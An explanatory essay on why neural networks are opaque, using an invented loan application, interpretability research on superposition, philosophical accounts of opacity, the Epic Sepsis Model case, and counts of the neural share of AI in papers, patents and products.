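# The growing share of AI systems built on opaque neural networks, and what is at stake for society

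## What a neural network is and why its spread causes concern

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training process has adjusted, rather than on rules that people wrote. Neural networks recognise faces, turn speech into text, translate, and write the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They are a form of machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. Machine learning that uses networks with many layers is called deep learning.

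The method is decades old, but its present popularity dates largely from 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, a network that identified objects in photographs far more accurately than earlier programs. In a commentary, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) compares AlexNet with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, which its engineers fully understood. He observes that neural networks have become harder to understand as they have grown, even for the people who build them. Since a program is a list of exact instructions, an example will help explain how this can be true.

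### One loan application, four programs

In this invented example, Dana wants to borrow €10,000 from her bank. She earns €30,000 a year, already owes €9,000, has missed two payments in the past three years and has held her current job for four years. The bank could process these facts in several ways.

The oldest approach is a list of written rules. Suppose the bank has three rules, which refuse anyone who earns less than €18,000, has missed more than three payments, or would owe more than 60 per cent of their yearly income with the new loan included. Dana passes the first two, but the loan would bring her debts to €19,000, or 63 per cent of her income, so the bank turns her down under the third. A clerk can tell her which rule stopped her and that a loan of €9,000 would have been approved. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) give another example, a simplified aircraft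 autopilot that lifts the nose if it drops. Real rule books are longer, but people can still trace which condition set off which action.

A points score replaces the rules with weights, one for each fact, and a pass mark, here 35.

| Fact about Dana | Amount | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income, in thousands of euros | 30 | +2 | +60 |
| Existing debt, in thousands of euros | 9 | −3 | −27 |
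| Missed payments | 2 | −10 | −20 |
| Years in present job | 4 | +4 | +16 |
| Total | | | 29 |

Dana falls six points short. With one fewer missed payment, she would have scored 39 and got the loan. A committee may have chosen the weights, or a computer may have worked them out from past loans. Rudner and Toner describe a model with computed weights, called a linear model, that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. Each parameter belongs to one named factor, so the model is still readable, which shows that training alone does not make a program unreadable.

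Gradient boosting goes further by adding up the results of many small decision trees, which are short branching series of yes-or-no questions. Each new tree is built to reduce the errors left by those before it. In the first tree, Dana might get −0.30 because she has missed more than one payment, owes more than €8,000 and has been in her job for less than five years. The second tree might give her +0.04. *XGBoost* (2016), the paper behind a popular boosting program, describes the prediction as the sum over all the trees. With 500 trees of three questions each, the model applies 1,500 questions to Dana's four facts and adds up the 500 resulting numbers. If the total is −0.42 and the bank refuses anyone below zero, it refuses Dana.

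Each line of that calculation makes sense by itself, but the number of lines makes the whole hard to explain. Debt may appear in 300 of the trees, with different thresholds and alongside different facts, raising the sum in some and lowering it in others. A clerk could check the whole printout and still be unable to give Dana a simple explanation. The method used here, gradient boosting, is not a neural network, and *FairXGBoost* (2020) lists explainability among the reasons for the method's appeal in finance. That claim is reasonable for one shallow tree but more doubtful for 500.

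A small neural network for the same job might have four inputs, two layers of eight units each, and one output unit. Each unit, or neuron (the likeness to brain cells is loose), multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The units in the two layers send on this sum, or zero if it is negative, while the output unit always sends on the sum unchanged. The first layer has 4 × 8 weights and 8 constants, or 40 parameters. The second has 8 × 8 weights and 8 constants, or 72 parameters. The output unit has 8 weights and one constant, or 9 parameters, which brings the total to 121.

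One unit in the first layer receives Dana's income and debt in tens of thousands of euros (3.0 and 0.9), her missed payments (2) and her years in the job (4). It multiplies these by its weights, which are 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and −0.1, then adds the results and a constant of 0.2. This gives 1.5 − 1.08 + 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.82.

From this step on, the calculation is hard to explain in words. Anyone can check that 0.82 is correct, but it doesn't measure anything a banker has a name for. It rises with both income and missed payments, and falls with both debt and years in the job. The second layer combines it with seven other unnamed quantities, and the output unit combines the results into a single number, say −0.31, so Dana does not get her loan. The clerk could read her all 121 parameters, but they would not give her a reason for the decision.

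Rudner and Toner object to the phrase "black box" for this reason. Researchers fully understand the mathematical operations and can look up every parameter, but they don't know how those numbers relate to the concepts people care about. Dana's network has only four inputs, so a patient analyst could still chart it from outside by feeding in thousands of imaginary applicants and noting where the refusals begin. A network that takes in a photograph or a page of text has far too many possible inputs for that.

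### What training leaves behind

A training program sets the 121 parameters using the bank's file of past loans. It starts with random values, feeds one past borrower's data into the network, and compares the output with what that borrower did. For each parameter, it then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, shifts the parameter a little in that direction, and goes on to the next borrower. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), general-purpose models go through this adjustment millions of times, until their output matches the training data.

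Nobody decides what the third unit of the first layer should stand for. The training procedure measures error, so a tidy arrangement of the parameters scores no better than a tangled one with the same error. An ordinary program has a feature because a programmer put it there, and one can often learn what it is for by asking the programmer or reading the design notes. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, makes this contrast in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), using the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver. He borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, much as a gardener supplies water and a trellis, and the exact structure emerges from them.

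People can understand some of that structure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that in networks for images, the first layers may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Amodei recalls a unit that responded to cars by drawing on other units that responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture. If all units were like this, understanding a network would be slow but feasible.

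In language networks, few neurons respond to only one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the typical example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, fragments of programming code and proper names, depending on the context. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, so each neuron serves many concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that some sharing is unavoidable when concepts outnumber neurons, and illustrates this with three colours represented in two dimensions.

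Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect on purpose in networks small enough to understand. One network had to store five features (their word for the concepts or properties a network represents) in two dimensions, so each stored feature became a direction on a flat sheet. The features differed in importance, and the experimenters varied how often each was present. When all were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

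Crowding the features together makes them interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature at full strength also registers at 31 per cent in each neighbour's direction. In the other two directions it registers as a negative number, which units like those in the two layers of Dana's network turn into zero. Adding a suitable constant can cancel the 31 per cent as well. This works as long as the features seldom occur together, which is why rarity matters in the experiment. Larger networks have far more room than a flat sheet, because although a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions exactly at right angles, the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

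Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of what they found in toy experiments carries over to real networks. Amodei reports that Anthropic has found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Both figures fit the toy experiments, though the first is the company's account of its own work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, suggests thinking of a trained network as a compressed version of a much larger, hypothetical network that would be readable because each neuron would have a single meaning.

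### Foundation models

Dana's network does one job, but much of the recent growth in AI comes from networks that do many. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for such a network, which is trained on broad data and can then be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A large language model, or LLM, is a foundation model that is trained mainly on text and produces text. In the first and longest phase of training, it commonly learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. Developers refine it in later phases, for instance by rewarding the answers that human judges prefer.

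The 2021 report used the example of GPT-3, an LLM from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, about 1.4 billion times as many as Dana's network. The report already found that the characteristics of such models were generally poorly understood. Five years later, Bengio and colleagues put the size of general-purpose models at billions or trillions of parameters and reported that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. Existing techniques for doing so require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who misuse them.

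A bank could paste Dana's whole application into an LLM and ask for a recommendation. The LLM would reply in fluent prose and give reasons if asked. But it generates those reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they may not describe the calculation that led to the recommendation.

### The argument from spread to risk

Many people who write about AI policy go on from these technical facts to a conclusion about society. Their reasoning has four premises:

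1. A growing share of AI systems are neural networks.
2. Nobody, their makers included, understands how these networks reach their outputs.
3. Neural networks increasingly make or shape high-stakes decisions, that is, decisions with serious effects on a person's health, liberty, income, housing or legal position.
4. Accountability for such decisions requires that understanding.

Therefore accountability is at risk, and research that supplies the missing understanding gains value.

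In this argument, accountability means that someone must explain and justify their conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. "Research" means interpretability research, which tries to find out what trained neural networks compute and how.

Rudner and Toner made nearly all of this argument in a 2021 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They saw increasingly complex machine learning systems spreading through credit scoring, medical diagnosis and hiring, with less and less human supervision. But laws and institutions depend on someone being able to find out how a decision was made, as when a job candidate sues for discrimination, a bank customer asks about a low credit limit or a soldier faces a court-martial. They concluded that machine learning systems in high-stakes settings must be interpretable, and that until research achieves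 this, it may be best to stick to simpler models whenever possible.

Amodei's recent essay states the argument clearly and with more urgency. He traces many of the risks of generative AI to opacity, meaning that a given person cannot find out how a system gets from its input to its output. He expects such systems to become central to the economy and national security, and calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. His version of the third premise differs, however, on cases like Dana's. He writes that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial uses, and that it is a legal obstacle in mortgage assessment because the law requires explainable decisions. Interpretability would then be valuable partly because it would open markets that are now closed, and Amodei says openly that Anthropic means to seek a commercial advantage there.

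A memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, emphasizes the growing desire to use these systems in high-stakes settings, from military and intelligence work to key sectors of the economy. The United States government accepted the second premise in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, conceding that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI welcomes the plan's recognition that interpretability matters for defence and national security uses. Bengio and colleagues support a milder form of the fourth premise. They argue that poor interpretability makes it harder to design oversight and to assign liability when AI systems cause harm, which leaves open the possibility of doing both without fully interpretable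 systems.

The argument also assumes that a trend across all AI, described in the first premise, extends to the programs that make decisions about people like Dana, described in the third. But the overall share of neural networks could rise for years while her bank kept using decision trees. The argument also uses "understanding" in two senses. In the second premise, it means something like knowing what the 0.82 stands for. In the fourth, it means whatever Dana, a court, or a regulator would need to contest the refusal. The argument works only if the second kind of understanding depends on the first.

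## What it means for a system to be opaque

The engineer who maintains Dana's network can rerun her application with one missed payment instead of two and see whether the output rises above zero. Dana can't, because she has no access to the program. Neither of them can say what the 0.82 in the first layer stands for. The network is the same in each case, so a system's opacity must depend on who is asking and what they want to know, as well as on the system itself.

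In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) writes that if a person affected by a decision system cannot know how it reached its output, the system is opaque "to that person". He adds that machine learning will typically be opaque to experts too.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys gives a more exact definition, written with computer simulations in mind. He calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the parts that bear on whether to accept the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

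Because the definition refers to a time, opacity can end when somebody learns something. The word "relevant" makes opacity depend on the question, since different people need different elements. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. The word "all" makes the standard severe, because not knowing one relevant element counts the same as knowing none. Humphreys recognized this and said that readers could define partial opacity for themselves. Decisions about loans or patients usually involve partial opacity.

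### Where the difficulty comes from

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. One is secrecy, when a company or state agency hides how its system works. Another is lack of training, when people have access to the code but can't read it. The last is the scale and form of learned models, which can keep even trained readers with full access from understanding them. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself, but treats what she says about learned models as a variant of Humphreys' idea.

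All three kinds of opacity could affect Dana. If her bank uses the points score and refuses to publish the weights, the obstacle is secrecy. If it publishes them as a statistical formula and she has never studied statistics, the obstacle is her lack of training. If it uses the neural network, she could have a doctorate in statistics and a printout of every parameter and still be unable to find the reason for its decision.

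A system can be opaque because of its scale or its form. The 500 decision trees are hard to follow because there are so many of them, while the small network is opaque because its intermediate results have no names. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out a further problem of scale. Developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, so a new version can replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it.

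### What a skilled person may still not know

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider detect 600 million particle collisions a second and keep about 100. Some of them have considered using deep learning to choose, and others object that nobody could then reconstruct why a collision was thrown away. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), starts from cases like this one. She sets secrecy and lack of training aside and asks what a skilled person with full access may still fail to know. Her answer has three levels:

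- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data.

A person can have any of these without the others. Creel describes cosmologists who found previously unknown coding errors by computing the same function with two standard software packages and comparing the results. They had known the algorithm, but not that the code departed from it. In her example of a run failure, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon. Nobody could find that error by reading the program. In Dana's case, a run failure might be a clerk typing her debt as €90,000 instead of €9,000. She could discover this without knowing anything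 about the model if the bank showed her the data it used.

Creel argues that a neural network is opaque at the functional level. An observer with the weights and an image can trace how each neuron responds, at least in a smaller network, and can know how the training algorithm works. But the observer still can't say how the learned procedure classifies the image, or how much each neuron contributed.

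### Transparent models and explained models

Computer scientists speak of interpretability more often than opacity. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's categories.

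Lipton separates two things people want: transparency, which shows how the model works, and explanation after the fact, which can be useful even if the workings stay hidden. If the bank showed Dana three past borrowers with similar finances who had failed to repay, she would learn something about the bank's refusal but nothing about the network's calculation.

He then gives three tests for transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough, for example, to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

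Dana's points score passes the first two tests easily. Her small network passes the first, since a patient person could do its 104 multiplications by hand in an afternoon, but fails the second. The 500 trees pass the second because their parts are readable, but there are far too many of them to pass the first. This is why Lipton rejects the common belief that linear models, rules and trees are inherently interpretable. A very long rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

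He also warns against trusting a model's readable parts too much. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone could read the weight correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

### A simple formula that its owner kept secret

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores a patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, say this first version was a penalised logistic regression. It works much like Dana's points score,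 except that it converts the total into a probability and a penalty keeps the weights small during training. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that outside researchers objected to the model's opacity because Epic treated it as proprietary.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model anyway in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 7 per cent of the stays. The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in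 Intensive Care*, it caught 33 per cent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alarms were correct.

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered imprecise. Results also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

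The model was therefore opaque for some questions and not for others. A hospital could check whether the scores were any good with only the scores and its own patient records, but it needed the formula to find out why they were poor. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotic orders as a predictor among the possible causes. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders may partly repeat what the doctor has just concluded. With a published list of weights, any clinician could have raised that objection in 2018. Disclosure alone would have made this model about as transparent as a model can be.

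### Thousands of trees

Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses gradient boosting instead. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. Even so, when the alarm was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

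Publishing a boosted model would help readers much less. Suppose Dana's bank uses 3,000 trees, each three questions deep. A clerk could check her score by hand in five hours, answering 9,000 questions at two seconds each. But her score uses only one path through each tree. A full tree of this depth has seven questions and eight possible end values, so the whole model has 21,000 questions and 24,000 values.

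Lipton anticipated this gap between the work needed for one prediction and the size of the model, and suggested that there may be two types of simulatability, one for each. Creel thinks that following one route is too weak a test in any case, because a model could pass it by luck, for instance on an input that immediately produces an error message, while the rest of the model remained impossible to understand. After five hours, the clerk would know every step that led to Dana's refusal but still could not say what sort of applicant the bank refuses.

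A bank that replaced its neural networks with boosted models would therefore still be unable to explain its decisions. But the obstacle in a boosted model is its size, which can be adjusted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* kept its decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth.

When the first Epic study appeared, an editorial in the same journal warned that more complex models might pose "insurmountable barriers" to testing by local hospitals, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported. The 2026 study is evidence against that warning, at least for hospitals that already run the model and have researchers available to test it. Testing a model without examining its internals requires its outputs and the patients' outcomes, and hospitals can get outputs from a boosted model as easily as from a regression.

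### A language model that anyone can download

Some developers publish all the parameters of a large language model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, inspect and alter it. Such a model is called open-weight. Its developer may still keep the training text private, but nothing about the trained network itself is secret.

Being able to read a neural network's parameters does little to help a person understand it. At one parameter per second, reading all 175 billion parameters of a model the size of GPT-3 would take more than 5,500 years. Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a human to examine each step, but Creel objects that examining a long program this way could take longer than a human lifetime. Even a reader who finished would still have the information in a form that is hard to understand.

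Publishing a neural network's parameters lets scientists record how each unit responds to a sentence, or switch some units off and see what changes. Nobody can do this through a chat window. Scientists would still have most of their investigation ahead of them after the parameters were published, whereas disclosure would have nearly completed an investigation of the first Epic model.

Wood and Rebera go further and say that systems based on neural networks are opaque both in practice and in principle. Their category of opacity in principle is broad, though, and includes cases in which people do not yet know the underlying mathematics or cannot fully identify what a system's layers mean. In Humphreys' terms, such ignorance makes a network opaque to us now. A network is essentially opaque only if human beings could never learn the relevant elements, and Wood and Rebera do not show this. Elhage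 and colleagues worked out how their toy networks stored each feature, so the neural network form does not by itself prevent people from understanding networks of that size. It is an open question whether people can do the same for a network with billions of parameters.

### An expert who cannot say how she knows

A nurse with thirty years of experience might look at a patient and say that he is becoming septic, and laboratory results might later prove her right. If the doctor asks how she knew, she might mention his colour and breathing, but admit that she has seen many patients with the same signs who were fine.

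Her judgement is opaque even to her, although she is hiding nothing and no one on the ward has better training. Crooked Timber (2026) points out that many processes in our own brains are inaccessible to us, although we can track what goes in and what comes out, and that people recognised similarly opaque processes in nature and society long before computers. Lipton observes that humans have none of his three forms of transparency. People explain themselves after the fact, and their explanations are unlikely to describe the mechanism in their brains. Her explanation may still be useful, since the doctor now knows to look at the patient's breathing.

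Wood and Rebera regard such judgement as a reason to keep people in charge of opaque machines. They argue that an experienced person responds to features of a situation that nobody can write down as rules, and that if anyone could, programmers would already have put them into the machine. The argument is weaker than it looks, because neural networks also do things that nobody could write down as rules, such as recognising a face. The fact that a skill can't be written down therefore doesn't show that only humans have it.

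The nurse's case does show that people sometimes rely on opaque judgement for good reasons. A hospital can check how often she has been right, ask a colleague to examine the patient and order a blood test. The same checks work on a machine, which is one reason some philosophers, as Müller notes, suspect a double standard in the demand for explanations of machine decisions. But the checks don't work equally well everywhere. A blood test can settle within hours or days whether the patient has sepsis, while a bank that refuses Dana a loan never finds out whether she would have repaid it.

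### Which remedy fits which obstacle

If a system is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret, disclosure is enough to fix the problem, as it would have been for the first Epic model and would be for Dana's points score. Owners have some reasons to resist disclosure besides protecting their trade. Lipton describes how borrowers raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio without making them any better at repaying. The more exactly a lender publishes its weights, the easier this becomes. Even if a formula is kept from the public, however, a regulator or a hospital's own statisticians could inspect it in confidence.

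Teaching fixes a lack of training, and not everyone a system affects needs to be taught. Dana can rely on a consumer adviser who understands regression, just as she would rely on a lawyer to read a contract. She needs someone on her side who has both the skill and the access.

Neither remedy does much about scale and form. For those, the owner has to use a different model, such as a points score or a few shallow trees, or scientists have to work out how to describe what the existing model has learned, as interpretability research attempts to do. Mistaking one obstacle for another wastes effort. For example, a law requiring the bank to publish its network would not help Dana, and a breakthrough in interpretability would not have helped hospitals that Epic did not allow to see a regression formula.

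Creel adds that partial transparency is often enough. Someone who suspects a typing error needs to see one run, and someone who suspects a software bug needs to compare the code with the algorithm. She disagrees with Humphreys, who by her account advises giving up on transparency where opacity is unavoidable and relying on trial and error instead. She thinks a good track record matters, but that scientists also need some access to the process to catch errors that no independent check would reveal.

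### How much of the premise survives

The second premise of the argument from spread to risk, that nobody, including the makers, understands how neural networks reach their outputs, is too strong if taken literally. The makers know the arithmetic and the training procedure, and they can usually recover what went into a given run and find out how a different input would have changed the output. For large networks, they lack a description of the learned procedure that people can follow and use to predict how it will treat unfamiliar inputs. The premise is about what Creel calls functional transparency. It holds to different degrees, since small networks are easier to understand than large ones, and it describes current knowledge, which may change.

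Under the narrower premise, many of Dana's questions can still be answered. Whatever kind of program the bank uses, it can tell her whether it recorded her debt correctly and whether it would have approved a loan of €9,000. She might also suspect that the program treats her years in the job as a stand-in for her age. With the points score, she can see the weight on job tenure and argue about whether it is justified. With a network, the bank can compare refusal rates for older and younger applicants, and a large gap would support her suspicion. But if the bank has given her whole application to an LLM, the comparison will not show whether the model inferred her age from her job history, her first name or the way she writes. At present, nobody can reliably determine this from the model's parameters.

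## How to count the share of AI built on neural networks

The argument that the spread of neural networks creates risk starts from the premise that a growing share of AI systems are neural networks. Wood and Rebera similarly write that opaque types of AI are "increasingly in use in society at large", but they give no count. Calculating the share requires choosing a total to divide by, and that choice can change the answer greatly.

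Suppose a bank runs 100 AI systems, 20 of them neural networks. The systems make 10 million decisions a month, mostly split-second checks on card payments, and the neural networks make 9 million of those decisions. The bank also decides 20,000 loan applications a month, and neural networks decide 2,000 of them.

| What the bank counts | Total | Neural | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 100 | 20 | 20% |
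| Decisions per month | 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 90% |
| Loan decisions per month | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |

All three figures are correct, but the 90 per cent figure would badly mislead anyone worried about loans, because it would fall only to 89.98 per cent if the bank stopped using networks for loans altogether.

The bank could also count customers. If they all carry a card, a neural network has made a decision about every one of them.

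Neural networks would make up an even larger share of AI if we measured it by computing. Dana's points score takes four multiplications, while an LLM the size of GPT-3 does roughly one multiplication for each of its 175 billion parameters every time it writes a word or part of a word. Writing one word therefore takes about as much arithmetic as 44 billion points scores. If the bank ran a single busy chatbot of that size, neural networks would do nearly all of its AI computing, whatever it used for loans.

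### Research papers

Papers are public and easy to search, so researchers have counted them more carefully than anything else. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) collected 1.84 million papers from arXiv, an online archive where scientists post work before peer review. AI papers made up 20 per cent of everything posted in the first half of 2020, and 60 per cent of all the AI papers were posted after 2018. Within AI, topics related to images and language grew quickly, while those related to symbolic methods, which use written rules and logic, lost ground.

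The study gives no single percentage for deep learning, and one of its findings suggests that such a figure would be hard to get. Topics typical of the archive's Neural and Evolutionary Computing category declined in the 2010s, just as neural networks were becoming popular. Klinger and colleagues suggest that researchers developed many of the new techniques in fields such as computer vision, so the techniques appear there instead. Relying on the category's name would therefore have given the false impression that neural networks were in decline.

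The count from a keyword search depends on the phrases chosen. *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) searched Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings, for 30 phrases and found 260,459 documents from 1990 to 2018. Searching for "deep learning" alone would have found 15,085. Adding "neural network" would have raised that to 219,782, including papers on networks with only one hidden layer and some on nerve cells.

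These shares are small because they are fractions of all the papers in a field, not only those about AI. In 2018 the documents made up 2.6 per cent of papers in technology, 1.02 per cent in the physical sciences and 0.3 per cent in the life sciences. But in a single year these shares had grown by about 18 per cent in technology, 42 per cent in the physical sciences and 47 per cent in the life sciences.

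Whether the share is growing also depends on the starting date. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. The leading topic in the early 1990s was the multilayer perceptron, the type of neural network that Dana's bank uses in the invented example. It gradually lost that position, and newer kinds of network began to rise rapidly only around 2012. According to Bianchini and colleagues, deep networks had needed more computing power than earlier hardware could supply, and other methods did about as well with much less. A study starting in 1992 would therefore have recorded a decline before any growth.

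Other histories agree that deep learning spread after 2012, at least at the centre of the field. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) found that terms related to deep learning became more common at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, while older methods became less popular. AI Index (2021), a yearly report from Stanford University, found that the number of deep learning papers on arXiv grew almost sixfold in five years. However, the number of AI papers of all kinds was also growing, so this increase does not measure the growth in deep learning's share.

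Someone who read only papers from the leading conferences would overestimate how far machine learning as a whole has moved toward deep learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compared papers from two of these conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, with 579,973 papers from across machine learning. It used papers from a third conference, ICLR, to represent deep learning. Over time, the NeurIPS and ICML papers became more like the ICLR papers, while the other machine learning papers became less like them.

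The most recent counts vary widely because they examine different fields and divide by different totals. *From inference to prediction* (2026) covers machine learning across the sciences from 1990 to 2025. Logistic regression, the method behind the first Epic Sepsis Model, appears in 11 per cent of the papers, neural networks in 7 per cent and deep learning in 4 per cent. These figures pool more than three decades, so they understate how common deep learning is now. Regression's share has fallen since 2016, and the use of deep learning has grown exponentially since 2015.

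*Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) reports that deep learning had reached 5 per cent of astronomy papers by 2025, about the same share as older machine learning. A paper that used both counted as deep learning, which raises deep learning's share relative to that of the older methods.

*Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) found that neural networks make up 32.2 per cent of all mentions of machine learning algorithms in research on concrete, ahead of tree-based and related methods at 20.6 per cent. The networks' share has fallen in recent years, while that of tree-based methods has grown. This is only one small field, but it shows that a shift towards neural networks can stop or reverse.

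*An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026) reports a much higher share, with 4,656 of 6,956 natural science papers (67 per cent) using deep learning. A high share is to be expected, because these papers were candidates for a study of how scientists reuse deep learning models. The study also reports that papers without deep learning still outnumber those with it every year, presumably based on a wider set of papers.

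Foundation models are all neural networks, so their use gives a minimum for the neural share. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that in 2024, 38 per cent of papers in linguistics used or adapted a foundation model, compared with 19 per cent in computer science and 4.3 per cent in engineering. These figures exclude papers that only mentioned one. Much of the gap between linguistics and engineering is probably due to data, since linguists work with text.

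### Patents

Patents are a little closer to use, because companies file them for inventions they hope to sell. The United Nations' intellectual property agency, WIPO (2019), found that patent applications involving machine learning rose from 9,567 in 2013 to 20,195 in 2016. Of the 2016 applications, 6,506 involved neural networks and 2,399 involved deep learning; WIPO listed the two categories separately.

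WIPO does not give the share, but one can estimate it. Neural network patent applications grew by an average of 46 per cent a year, which implies about 2,090 in 2013. They would then have made up 22 per cent of machine learning applications in 2013 and 32 per cent in 2016. Biometric Update's *Report shows rapid growth of AI patent applications* gives a figure of 118 deep learning applications for 2013. If no application fell under both headings, the combined share would have risen from 23 to 44 per cent. The true 2016 share is probably between 32 and 44 per cent, since an inventor could easily mention both in one application.

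The latest figures, from WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), cover a narrower category, generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The report counts patent families, each of which groups applications for the same invention. Generative AI accounted for 4.2 per cent of AI patent families published in 2017, 6.1 per cent in 2023 and 8.7 per cent in 2025, when over 435,000 AI patent families were published.

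The main types of model in that count are all neural networks, so it shows growth in one part of the neural share. It leaves out networks that recognise faces, transcribe speech or score borrowers, so the 8.7 per cent is not comparable with the 32 per cent from 2016 and does not show that neural networks have become less common.

Patent counts also depend on how companies file. The number of generative AI patent families roughly doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment company, had 2,985 of these families, nearly all published in 2025, equal to almost a sixth of the increase. WIPO regards a family's appearance in two or more jurisdictions as a sign that the owner expects to make money from the invention. Only about 9 per cent of the generative AI families published in 2025 had done so, and many of the others may never become products.

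### Products

In image recognition, the turning point for neural networks was AlexNet in 2012. The switch is harder to date in other products, because a company can replace the model behind a service without changing what customers see. Published accounts of a switch at least establish the latest date it could have happened.

By October 2018, neural networks had contributed to breakthroughs in speech recognition and were in use for translation and chatbots, according to BigDATAwire's *Deep Learning Is Great, But Use Cases Remain Narrow* (2018). WIPO wrote in the press release for its 2019 report that they had "revolutionized machine translation". Klinger and colleagues add search engines, digital assistants and social networking sites to the mainstream products that use deep learning. The switch to neural networks in all these products was therefore well under way before ChatGPT appeared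 in November 2022.

A search engine or an assistant is rarely a single model. Klinger and colleagues mention that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with a traditional method of searching through possible moves. Anyone counting AI systems has to decide whether to count such a combination as neural.

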